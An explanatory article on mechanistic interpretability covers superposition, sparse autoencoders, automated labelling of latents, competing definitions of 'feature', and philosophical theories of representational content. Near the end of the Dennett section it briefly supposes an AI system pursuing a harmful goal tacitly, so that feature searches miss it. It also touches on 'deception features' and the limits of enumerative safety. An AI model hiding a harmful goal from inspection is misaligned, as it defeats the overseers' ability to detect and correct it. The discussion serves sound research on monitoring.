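# "True features" in neural networks: why they are hard to define, and how researchers tell that a description is missing a key detail

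## Neurons, directions and the labels researchers give them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside neural networks to find out how they turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process gradually adjusts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the people who design this process specify how a model learns but not what it learns. One common way to find out what a model has learned is to pick a small part of the network, observe which inputs make it active, and attach a short description such as "Arabic script". Researchers have now produced millions of these descriptions, any of which may be wrong or leave out something important.

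### A layer as a list of numbers

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Most of this research concerns language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a list of numbers for each token at every layer. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number in that position is the neuron's activation. A layer with 512 neurons therefore represents each token as 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space called the activation space.

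Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and their activations are (3, 4) on one sentence and (5, 0) on another. The first neuron is active on both sentences, so it doesn't distinguish them well. Multiplying the first activation by 0.8 and the second by −0.6, then adding the results, gives 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 for the first sentence and 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 0 = 4 for the second. A weighted combination like this is a direction, and its value can be read like a neuron's activation, so this direction is inactive on the first sentence and active on the second.

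A unit is anything inside a network whose activity on an input is a single number, so neurons and directions are both units. A feature is the property that a unit is supposed to encode, though researchers dispute the word's exact definition.

One reason to take directions seriously is that a neuron in the next layer can pick up any direction in a single step, because it starts by computing a weighted sum of the activations it receives (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). Individual neurons still have a special status in some parts of a network, because each activation there passes separately through a nonlinear function. In other parts, one could rotate the axes and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes, so nothing singles out individual neurons.

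### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers can rarely label a language model neuron by neuron, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. When a member of the Anthropic team scored units blind for how well he could interpret them, the median neuron got zero, because he could not even guess what it stood for.

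The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colour in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. In their example, two neurons have to store amounts of red, green and blue. Each colour has an arrow, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). A mixture is stored as the sum of the three arrows, each scaled by the amount of its colour. The first neuron's value depends on all three colours, so the neuron is polysemantic by construction.

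The drawback is that two different colours can land on the same point. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lands on (0.33, 0). So does a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because the first neuron's value is 1 − 0.33 − 0.33, or about 0.33, and the green and blue cancel on the second neuron. The ambiguity disappears if no input contains more than two of the three colours. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that only a few of the stored features can be present at once.

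Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Since these directions are not exactly perpendicular, each active feature also registers faintly on the directions of others, an effect known as interference.

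Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without it, as a small example from Bricken and colleagues shows. A network has a single on–off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires only in A, the network predicts perfectly there and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

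### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie on overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Its learned units are called latents.

An SAE takes in the layer's list of numbers, x. Its first half, the encoder, turns x into a list z, usually much longer, with one number per latent. To get that number the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. In a well-trained SAE most latents come out at zero. The second half, the decoder, goes the other way. Each latent has its own fixed direction d in activation space, and the decoder scales every direction by its latent's activity and adds them up, along with a constant b:

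x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The result, x̂, is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large body of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the rewritten version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. Researchers set λ to choose how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. They also hold each direction at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without any gain in sparsity, by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate.

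An SAE with the three colour arrows as its directions could reconstruct the point (0.33, 0) as a third of red, which is dark red, or as full red with two thirds each of green and blue, which is salmon pink. Both reconstructions have zero error, but the penalty is 0.33λ for the first and 2.33λ for the second, so the loss is lower for dark red. If the input was salmon pink, the SAE's description is wrong, and researchers can't detect the mistake from the loss.

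The penalty has the side effect of reducing the activity of latents that should be strongly active. Several newer designs avoid this. For example, a top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents on each input.

The researcher picks the number of latents, m, before training starts, because nothing in the procedure determines it. For a single layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with as few as 512 latents and as many as 131,072, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096. Of those 4,096 latents, 168 never became active on 100 million tokens of text.

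One of the 4,096 latents responds to Arabic script, and no neuron in the layer matches it. The latent's direction has a weight of at least 0.1, positive or negative, on 27 different neurons. The team searched the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly and found only one Arabic example across all the neurons. Anyone studying that model one neuron at a time would have missed the feature.

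### Switching a unit off or turning it up

A unit that is active whenever Arabic appears might still have no effect on what the network does next. Researchers test for an effect by changing the unit's activity. In ablation, they set it to zero or to its average, then run the rest of the network to see what changes. In steering, they raise or lower it and look at the output.

When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the latent at its highest observed value, and the model continued with text that fit the label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give another example from Llama 3.1, a larger model that anyone can download. Without intervention, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it completed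 it with coffee when they turned up a coffee latent.

### How a label gets written

Training an SAE produces latents without names. To name one, researchers run a large amount of text through the network, collect the passages on which the latent was most active, and write a label summarising what those passages have in common. Labelling a million latents by hand is impractical, so researchers usually have a second language model write the labels. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), an early large-scale effort, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The vast majority of those labels scored poorly.

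In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a later version of automated labelling. They run 10 million tokens through a model and its SAE and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they select 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark which tokens it fired on and how strongly, and ask a language model for a short interpretation. This costs about $200 per million latents. One latent fired on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

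The choice of passages affects the label a good deal. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples tends to give precise labels that miss the latent's weaker activity, while drawing examples evenly from the whole range can give labels too broad to be informative. Strong examples can also hide polysemanticity, because many neurons that seem to have one meaning at their strongest activations have several when weaker activations are included. Bricken and colleagues sampled at every level for this reason.

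A simpler method, used in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), labels each latent with the five tokens that activated it most strongly. It covered 99% of 131,072 latents without using a language model. In a more elaborate method, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent proposes competing labels and tests them on specially written prompts. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that this gives better results than a single attempt.

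Some units are better labeled by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, so a label based on them would be long and messy.

Researchers differ in how much they rely on labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats labels as short reference points for the reader, not as definitive names. That caution seems wise. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) reports a latent whose automatic label looked somewhat inaccurate on inspection, because the latent appeared to fire on verbs that take a body part as an argument.

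### Unit, label or test

Ronge and colleagues found a latent with the automatic label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was active on text about exposure to loud noise and exposure to new ideas, which fit the label, but also on text about a photographer getting the right exposure for a sunset. They list three possible faults, each of which needs a different fix: the latent might combine several concepts, the label might misdescribe it, or the steering test might have failed.

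Better wording can't give a good short label to a badly chosen unit, such as the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. SAEs can also produce bad units. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activity out of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained four kinds of SAE on it. When some features were common and others rare, as in real text, all four reconstructed the activity fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Researchers can't measure this recovery rate in a real language model, because they don't know its true directions.

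A wrong label is easier to fix when the unit itself is consistent. Another of the Llama latents was labeled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent tracks the letters "coff", and a label describing that would fit both observations. Ronge and colleagues are more critical, because latents were extracted to find human concepts, not strings of letters. Their criticism is of the unit, so correcting the label would not resolve it.

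When a neuron's label is wrong, the evidence often doesn't show whether the neuron was described badly or has no short description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates in even GPT-4's most confident neuron labels, and either problem could explain them.

A test can wrongly reject a label as well as wrongly support one. Ronge and colleagues steered a latent labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" while the model completed a sentence about its favourite sport. At a steering strength of 1, the answer changed from baseball to soccer, but at a strength of 2 the model mentioned tennis. A researcher who tested only a strength of 1 would have rejected a label that the result at 2 supports.

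Other tests are too lenient. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near their random starting values, which made the SAEs much less able to learn the models' own directions. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard automatic test of labels, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

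## What "feature" has been taken to mean

Researchers can't establish whether an SAE has found a network's features until they agree on what a feature is, and they use the word in at least half a dozen ways. *Zoom In*, an early essay on analysing networks piece by piece, describes features as "the fundamental unit of neural networks". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses nearly the same phrase, but the phrase alone doesn't explain how to recognise a feature.

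### Three working definitions

Elhage and colleagues wanted a single word for all the recognisable properties that neurons and directions respond to, such as curves in an image or the gender of a word. They considered three definitions and were not fully satisfied with any.

Under the first definition, a feature is any function of the input, meaning any rule that assigns a value to each possible input. This definition is too broad. "Cat" and "car" look like two features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures of them, yet all four are functions of the input. Together, the mixtures also carry the same information as "cat" and "car". If c is the amount of cat in a picture and r is the amount of car, then s = c + r and d = c − r determine c and r, because c = (s + d)/2 and r = (s − d)/2.

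Sparsity is one reason to prefer cat and car over their sum and difference. Suppose a layer stores cat and car on two perpendicular directions of length one, and a picture shows one cat and no car. An SAE with those two directions needs one active latent, and its penalty is λ. An SAE whose directions are the sum and the difference, also of length one, needs two latents at about 0.71 each, and its penalty is about 1.41λ. But sparsity is an extra assumption about the data and the network that the first definition doesn't include.

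The second definition limits features to concepts in the input that humans can understand. Elhage and colleagues object that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on an important chemical structure that no human understands yet. Under this definition, the structure would become a feature only once someone understood it, even if the network stayed the same.

On the third definition, a property of the input is a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. Curves qualify because curve detectors consistently appear in capable vision networks. A property that shares a polysemantic neuron would qualify if a larger network reliably gave it its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with this definition in mind, but they called it "slightly circular" and warned against settling on any definition too early.

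A forum post titled *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?* objects that the third definition begs the question, because it doesn't specify which things a large enough network would have a neuron for. The objection is largely fair, since a claim about a larger network that nobody has trained is little help to someone studying a unit in an existing one. But the word "reliably" makes the definition partly testable, because researchers can check whether separately trained networks keep developing the same units.

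### Definitions based on what the network does

Many researchers define features as the basic parts of the algorithm that the network carries out. They often compare their work to decompiling, or recovering readable source code from a program's machine instructions. On this view, features are like the variables in the source code. But a network may not carry out any one clean algorithm, and if it does, researchers may not recognise it. They have already revised, more than once, their account of one small network that does clock arithmetic.

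In everyday use the word is looser. Researchers call something a feature if it is a noticeable property of the input, the network represents it, and changing the representation changes the network's behaviour in a sensible way. Ronge and colleagues quote a stricter version from Freiesleben (2026), who sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept:

1. The part is active when the input contains instances of the concept.
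2. Manipulating the part changes the role that the concept plays in the model's prediction.

In Freiesleben's example, part of a network represents addition if it is active every time the network adds, and if removing it stops the network from solving common addition problems. Ronge and colleagues adopt these two conditions as their working test of whether an SAE latent is interpretable, although they call the latent itself a "feature".

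Read literally, the conditions are too easy to meet, because neither requires the part to be inactive when the concept is absent. A unit that is active on every input, and that the rest of the network depends on, would meet them for addition and almost any other concept. Barez and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts the presence or expression of a concept and is causally relevant to it. A unit that is always equally active doesn't qualify, because its activity predicts nothing. They add that a structure can meet this definition without being the network's only or complete representation of the concept. For instance, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

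Theoretical work often avoids the problem by defining the features in advance. Elhage and colleagues, for example, knew the five features in their toy networks because they supplied them as five input numbers, but researchers don't supply a language model with a list of features.

### Three hard cases

The undiscovered protein structure counts as a feature if any function of the input does, and probably also if a feature is anything a large network dedicates a neuron to. Freiesleben's conditions are hard to apply to it, because a researcher needs instances of a concept before checking which part of the model responds to them. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, and they say it need not have a natural human description. Yet they also write that they use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable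 concepts. The structure therefore fits their formal definition but not their informal one. If features can lack a human description, a unit that nobody can label may still be valid.

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives a second hard case, the loop counter. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions. The counter has a simple and exact job, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Smith thinks a language model could contain variables like this, though it isn't obvious that any does.

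The counter is a feature if features are the variables of the network's algorithm, but it fits poorly with definitions that start from properties of the input. It qualifies as "any function of the input" only because the input determines everything a network computes. Freiesleben's first condition mentions instances in the input, which would exclude the counter, but the addition example concerns an operation the network performs, which is much closer to counting. The usual labelling method would work badly for the counter, because passages that made a network reach its fourth repetition might have nothing in common that a reader could see.

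Nearly every definition accepts both "dog" and "greyhound". A unit for dogs is active on every greyhound, and ablating it would probably damage the network's answers about greyhounds, so it meets Freiesleben's conditions for both concepts. Requiring the unit's activity to predict the concept helps somewhat, because most dogs aren't greyhounds. The definition based on large networks gives no clear answer because it doesn't specify a size, and one network might have a single neuron for dogs while a larger one has a neuron for each breed. Smith takes the case as a reason to doubt that the world is already divided into simple concepts for a network to find.

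### Features as directions

Whatever features are, most researchers have assumed that networks store them as directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues split it into two claims. The first, decomposability, is that a layer's activity can be described in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on one another's values. The second, linearity, is that each feature has its own direction. If features 1, 2 and so on are present in amounts x₁, x₂, …, and their directions are W₁, W₂, …, then the layer's activity is

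x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

This has the same form as the sum that an SAE's decoder computes, apart from the constant. The best-known example comes from systems that represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as one would expect if royalty and gender each had a direction.

Only the way a network stores a feature has to be linear. Whether a sentence is sarcastic, for example, is surely a complicated function of its words, but once the network has computed the answer, it can store it as an amount along one direction.

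There are several theoretical reasons to expect features to be directions, besides the next layer being able to read them in a single step. A neuron that compares its input with a template gives a larger number for a closer match. Storing features along separate directions can also help a network generalise, because what it learns about one feature can carry over to inputs far from those it has seen. A commenter on Smith's post suggested that if a network must make a yes-or-no decision about something, and the boundary between yes and no is flat, exactly one direction is perpendicular to that boundary. Without such a decision, the information may be spread over several dimensions.

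The hypothesis is hard to test because whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. Suppose two neurons store the time as a point on a clock face, with 12 o'clock at (0, 1), 3 o'clock at (1, 0), 6 o'clock at (0, −1) and 9 o'clock at (−1, 0). The hour isn't an amount along any one direction. The first neuron, for example, has the same value at 12 and at 6. But a defender of linearity could say that the layer stores two features, "nearer 3 than 9" and "nearer 12 than 6", each with its own direction. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that even nonlinear examples can be seen this way, as linear ones "with more exotic features".

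Smith distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which directions represent some or many of the features a network uses, from a strong version, in which they represent all or the vast majority. Smith calls the directions "atoms" and reserves "feature" for what they represent.

The weak version has good support. Barez and colleagues cite three kinds of evidence: simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from a network's activations, adding a single direction to those activations can change the network's behaviour in a chosen way, and SAEs find large numbers of directions that researchers can use for steering. Smith also called the weak version well supported. When some readers seemed doubtful, Smith explained that it claims only that researchers can often find uncontroversial examples of something a network represents along a direction.

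None of this establishes the strong version of the hypothesis. An SAE can only produce directions, so a long list of good latents doesn't show how much the network stores in other forms. Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples, including features that interact nonlinearly and features spread across several interacting subspaces. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

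### The argument for a complete catalogue

The idea that a network has a set of true features, which researchers could in principle list, depends on an argument that people seldom write out. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. A network's computation decomposes into features.
2. All or nearly all of these features are directions in activation space.
3. Each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network.
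4. Therefore a long enough list of directions and their labels is a complete description of the network.

Smith called this picture the strong feature hypothesis. He was unsure how many researchers would defend all of it, but thought several research plans depended on it. One plan, often called enumerative safety, is to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe. The plan could fail if the list missed a single feature. Anthropic's researchers thought their largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, was orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features. Ronge and colleagues note that the Anthropic researchers did not say precisely what a complete set would be.

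A plain sum of directions has trouble representing relations between things. If a network stored "the dog bit the man" as dog + bite + man, it would store "the man bit the dog" the same way. It has to mark who did what, perhaps by altering the dog direction depending on whether the dog is biting or bitten. An SAE might then find two directions for "dog". *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls these "echo" vectors and warns that they might affect the network's output differently even though they correspond to the same concept. A researcher who found one of them and steered with it could get an unexpected result. The paper also describes the opposite risk, that the way a network combines features systematically hides some of them from a search for meaningful directions.

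The third step, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, is independent of the second. A network might store everything as directions, some of which mean nothing to a person, as may be true of a direction that represents a loop counter. Or it might store only things a person can understand, but in a format more complicated than directions. So researchers who rank latents by how easily a person can interpret the text that activates them assume more than linearity and superposition.

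Smith's main objection to the third step is that concepts can be split and combined almost without limit. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three colours and three shapes. It needs only six directions, one for each colour and one for each shape. An SAE with spare capacity might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". Every label would be accurate and would sound simpler than the model's actual representation, but the list would not show that the model treats colour and shape separately. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own unrelated name and doesn't see that this is the opposite of a number system.

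A unit's meaning may also depend on where the network uses it. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these latents seemed to have a narrower role on the examples that activated them most across a large body of text. Smith doesn't think this narrower role shows what the latents mean in the relative-clause computation.

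Even if the first three steps were true, the conclusion would not follow from them alone, because a list of labelled directions omits how the network computes each one and what it does with the result. For example, the label "Arabic" fits a latent that only detects letters of the Arabic alphabet and one that is also sensitive to Arabic grammar, but the second would take far more explaining. A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that the full description should include the connections between features, but this gives up the idea that finding and labelling features is most of the work.

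### Explicit and tacit representation

Smith's most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In the essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, Dennett argued against the assumption that a system which models something must contain a part that stands for it. Such a part is an explicit representation, like a spreadsheet cell that holds a price. Dennett argued that a system can also represent something tacitly, by reliably behaving in the right way even though no part of it stands for the rule or fact behind the behaviour.

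Some knowledge has to be tacit, because otherwise using it would lead to an infinite regress. Suppose a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player still has to decide what to do with that picture, which is much the same problem as before. If each such decision required a further representation, the player would never move, so at some point a mechanism must act without consulting one. A network might therefore move its knights correctly through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, without any unit that represents the rule for how knights move.

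Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network for judging positions with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because, after a search 200 moves deep, the positions that follow A had better expected results. Some judgements about the strength of a position can be read from the network, and the final choice is explicit, since some variable must record it. But the reason for preferring A may exist only in the search as a whole, not in any single place in the system.

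AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that programmers wrote around the network, so the example doesn't show that language models have tacit knowledge of this kind. Smith acknowledges this, and would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights. The example shows only that a system can make good decisions for reasons that no part of it represents. That possibility matters for safety. Many animals act as if their goal were to spread their genes, but they do so through many separate behaviours and don't represent the goal anywhere inside them. If an AI system pursued a harmful goal in the same way, researchers looking for a "harmful goal" feature would find nothing.

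The regress argument refutes the idea that having a dog unit is what makes a network understand dogs, since the unit's activity is just a number that something else has to use. The claim that every intermediate result is stored along some direction could still be true, because the results could all be explicit even if the mechanisms that turn one into the next were tacit.

### Replies and a later verdict

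Several replies to Smith's post discussed how anyone could test the strong version. One commenter argued that researchers might be unable to distinguish a network for which the strong linear hypothesis is false from one for which it is true but whose features humans can't interpret. The commenter had worked on a large steering study in which many concepts did not steer well, and took this as weak evidence that networks don't represent those concepts linearly. Smith agreed that the linear hypothesis was hard to test separately, but thought its strongest forms predicted that, if there is a true set of features, a wide enough or well enough tuned SAE should converge on it. As far as Smith knew in 2024, nobody had found evidence of this, even in toy models.

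In a further exchange, Smith said the strong hypothesis would be in trouble if researchers found a mechanism that clearly did a job in the network but was hard to describe in terms of directions. Another commenter asked whether the nonlinear layers in every language model were straightforward examples. Smith agreed that this was the most natural reading. But work on toy models had encouraged researchers to think that whatever these layers did beyond handling directions was more like noise. Smith also said people can usually save the hypothesis from a counterexample by making their definition of "feature" vaguer.

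One reader thought physics offered a better comparison than philosophy. Physicists who study semiconductors treat a "hole", the absence of an electron, as if it were a particle, because this makes the material's behaviour easier to describe. Features might be convenient in the same way. Smith was unconvinced because philosophers of mind had worked on the very problem of how something inside a system comes to stand for a concept.

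Smith was firmer in a later review of the post, writing that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith now thought that the regress had probably always ruled out any version that included monosemanticity. Smith found it more defensible to treat directions as a network's main internal format without assuming that each has a human meaning, but remained sceptical of that version. By Smith's account, the strong view had once been widespread among interpretability researchers but had become much less common. People still found SAEs useful for exploring and debugging models, but more as approximations than as a way to find a model's true variables.

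### Usage in 2026

Researchers still do not share a definition of "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts, which requires a feature to be both linear and understandable to humans. It also associates "polysemantic" with features that combine several neurons. By that usage, the Arabic latent would be polysemantic, although researchers value it because it responds to one thing.

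*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature more carefully, as a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes. It has separate terms for the direction that encodes the pattern (the feature vector) and for how strongly the pattern is present (the feature activation). This separation prevents a common confusion about the claim that "some features are not linear". People who say this usually mean that the network doesn't store a property along a single direction, not that the property itself is unusual.

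*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four current uses of the word "feature": a neuron, a direction, an SAE latent, and a component of a circuit, which is a group of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. The paper itself defines a feature as "simply a subspace", meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent within a space of activations. This definition has the advantage of not assuming that a feature means anything, which requires separate evidence. But it also makes "true feature" an empty phrase, because every subspace is a feature, including one chosen at random.

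Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, want researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis too. Researchers who find a neuron that responds selectively to something should check whether the rest of the layer can still do the computation without it, and those who find a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of them would be enough. The paper draws on neuroscience, where researchers could still read information about an animal's task from a population of brain cells after excluding the cells that responded selectively to it.

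Joshi and colleagues also distinguish two standards that a claim about a feature might have to meet. When researchers report a "deception feature", they might mean that the network really has a representation of deception and computes with it. Or they might mean only that treating the unit as a deception detector helps them predict and steer the model. Joshi and colleagues think much interpretability research implies the first claim but demonstrates only the second.

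## Why the same firing pattern fits several descriptions

Anyone who claims that a network really represents deception must explain what makes a unit stand for deception rather than for something that often accompanies it, such as talk of secrets. Philosophers call what a state stands for its content. They have debated for decades what determines content, mostly in minds and brains, and much of that debate has used a frog as its example.

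### The frog and the fly

The frog *Rana pipiens* catches flies with its tongue. Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues described the mechanism in 1959. When a small, dark object moves across the frog's field of view, certain cells in its visual system fire, and the frog shoots out its tongue. In the frog's natural surroundings, these objects are often flies, which are food. A passing air-gun pellet can set off the same response.

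Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, sets out three plausible contents for the activity of the frog's cells: a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. Which one we choose determines when the frog has made a mistake. If the activity stands for a small, dark, moving thing, it is correct when a pellet goes by. If it stands for a fly, responding to the pellet is an error. If it stands for food, responding to the pellet is still an error, and so is responding to a poisonous fly.

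The three contents form a sequence, because the frog reacts to small, dark, moving things in order to catch flies, and catches flies in order to eat. The philosopher Karen Neander calls the contents at the start of such a sequence "low" and those at the end "high". Suppose that 80 of every 100 objects that activate the cells are edible. The signal is then correct all 100 times if it has the low content, but only 80 times if it has the high content. However, a correct signal is more useful to the frog if it means food than if it means a dark speck. It isn't obvious whether accuracy or usefulness should count for more.

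### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state stands for whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls this the crude causal theory and gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Jerry Fodor, the theory's best-known critic, showed that it can't describe this as a mistake:

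1. A state stands for whatever triggers it.
2. Blowing paper triggered the state that cats usually trigger.
3. So the state stands for "cat or blowing paper".
4. Blowing paper is a cat or blowing paper, so the state was correct.

The same steps turn every would-be error into a correct response. Under the crude theory, the frog's cells represent "fly, or pellet, or anything else that sets the cells off". This is called the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the third step. It is serious because many philosophers think a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything.

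Replacing causes with correlations doesn't help much, because the cells' activity correlates with small dark things, flies, food, and a certain pattern of light on the frog's retina. Fred Dretske proposed a stricter relation, under which a state indicates something only if the probability of that thing given the state is exactly one under the right background conditions. That would exclude flies, since pellets also activate the cells, but it would also make error impossible as long as the conditions hold.

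Another repair is to count only what triggers the state under normal conditions. A fox in fog might trigger someone's "dog" state, but in good light only dogs would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports two of Fodor's objections. The first is that the state might then stand for "dog in good light" instead of "dog". The second is that if the state means "dog" in good light, it is unclear why it shouldn't mean "dog or fox" in fog. Normal conditions also don't help to decide whether the frog's state stands for the fly or the fly's image on the retina, because both are present whenever the frog sees a fly properly.

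### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to rank the causes. Foxes trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, since people mistake foxes for dogs. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too. But if people became better at recognising foxes, dogs would go on triggering it as before. The dependence runs one way, so Fodor called it asymmetric. In his theory, a state means X if three conditions hold:

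1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and the reverse is not true.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from Xs would immediately break the others.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation isn't a thought about food.

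The theory favours the low content in the frog's case. If flies turned white, they would presumably stop activating the cells, while dark pellets would still activate them. The link from flies therefore depends on the link from small, dark, moving things, and not the other way round. But a dark object activates the cells only by casting a certain pattern on the retina, and a projector that produced the same pattern would activate them without any object. By Fodor's conditions, the cells would then stand for the pattern. An animal that detects something by sight, sound and smell has no single pattern of this kind, but then there may be no fundamental link either, in which case the theory gives no answer.

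Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that an electrode could trigger almost any brain state whether or not dogs could, so the second condition would fail for nearly every state. Steering raises a similar problem for networks, because a researcher can increase a unit's activity without any input that contains the labelled property. A defender could exclude such interventions as artificial, but would have to explain what makes them artificial without mentioning what the state means. Critics also ask why foxes should be able to produce a particular chemical event in the brain only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the event means "dog", but this is what the theory was supposed to explain.

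### What the detector responds to, and what its user needs

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because pumping is why natural selection preserved hearts, and a damaged heart still has this function even if it can't pump. Teleosemantic theories explain content through functions. They allow for error because a state can have the function of indicating something and sometimes fail to do so.

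Dretske, who developed an early version, saw that it was often unclear which function to name. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. If the magnets' function is to indicate where oxygen is low, they misinformed the bacteria, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly.

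Fodor made a similar point about the frog. If flies and small, dark, moving things always occur together where frogs live, snapping at one is just as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that a heart's pumping and thumping always occur together too, yet only the pumping helped animals survive. This reply rules out side effects such as thumping, but it doesn't settle which description fits the frog, because the object's appearance and its nutritional value both helped to feed the frog.

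Neander decides by looking at the system that produces the signal. According to Collier's *Seeing Past Causes*, she holds that a state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. A frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutrition, so natural selection can't have favoured it for that sensitivity. She concludes that the cells stand for something small, dark and moving. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet is unlucky but hasn't misrepresented it. Frogs can still make errors, as when those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand.

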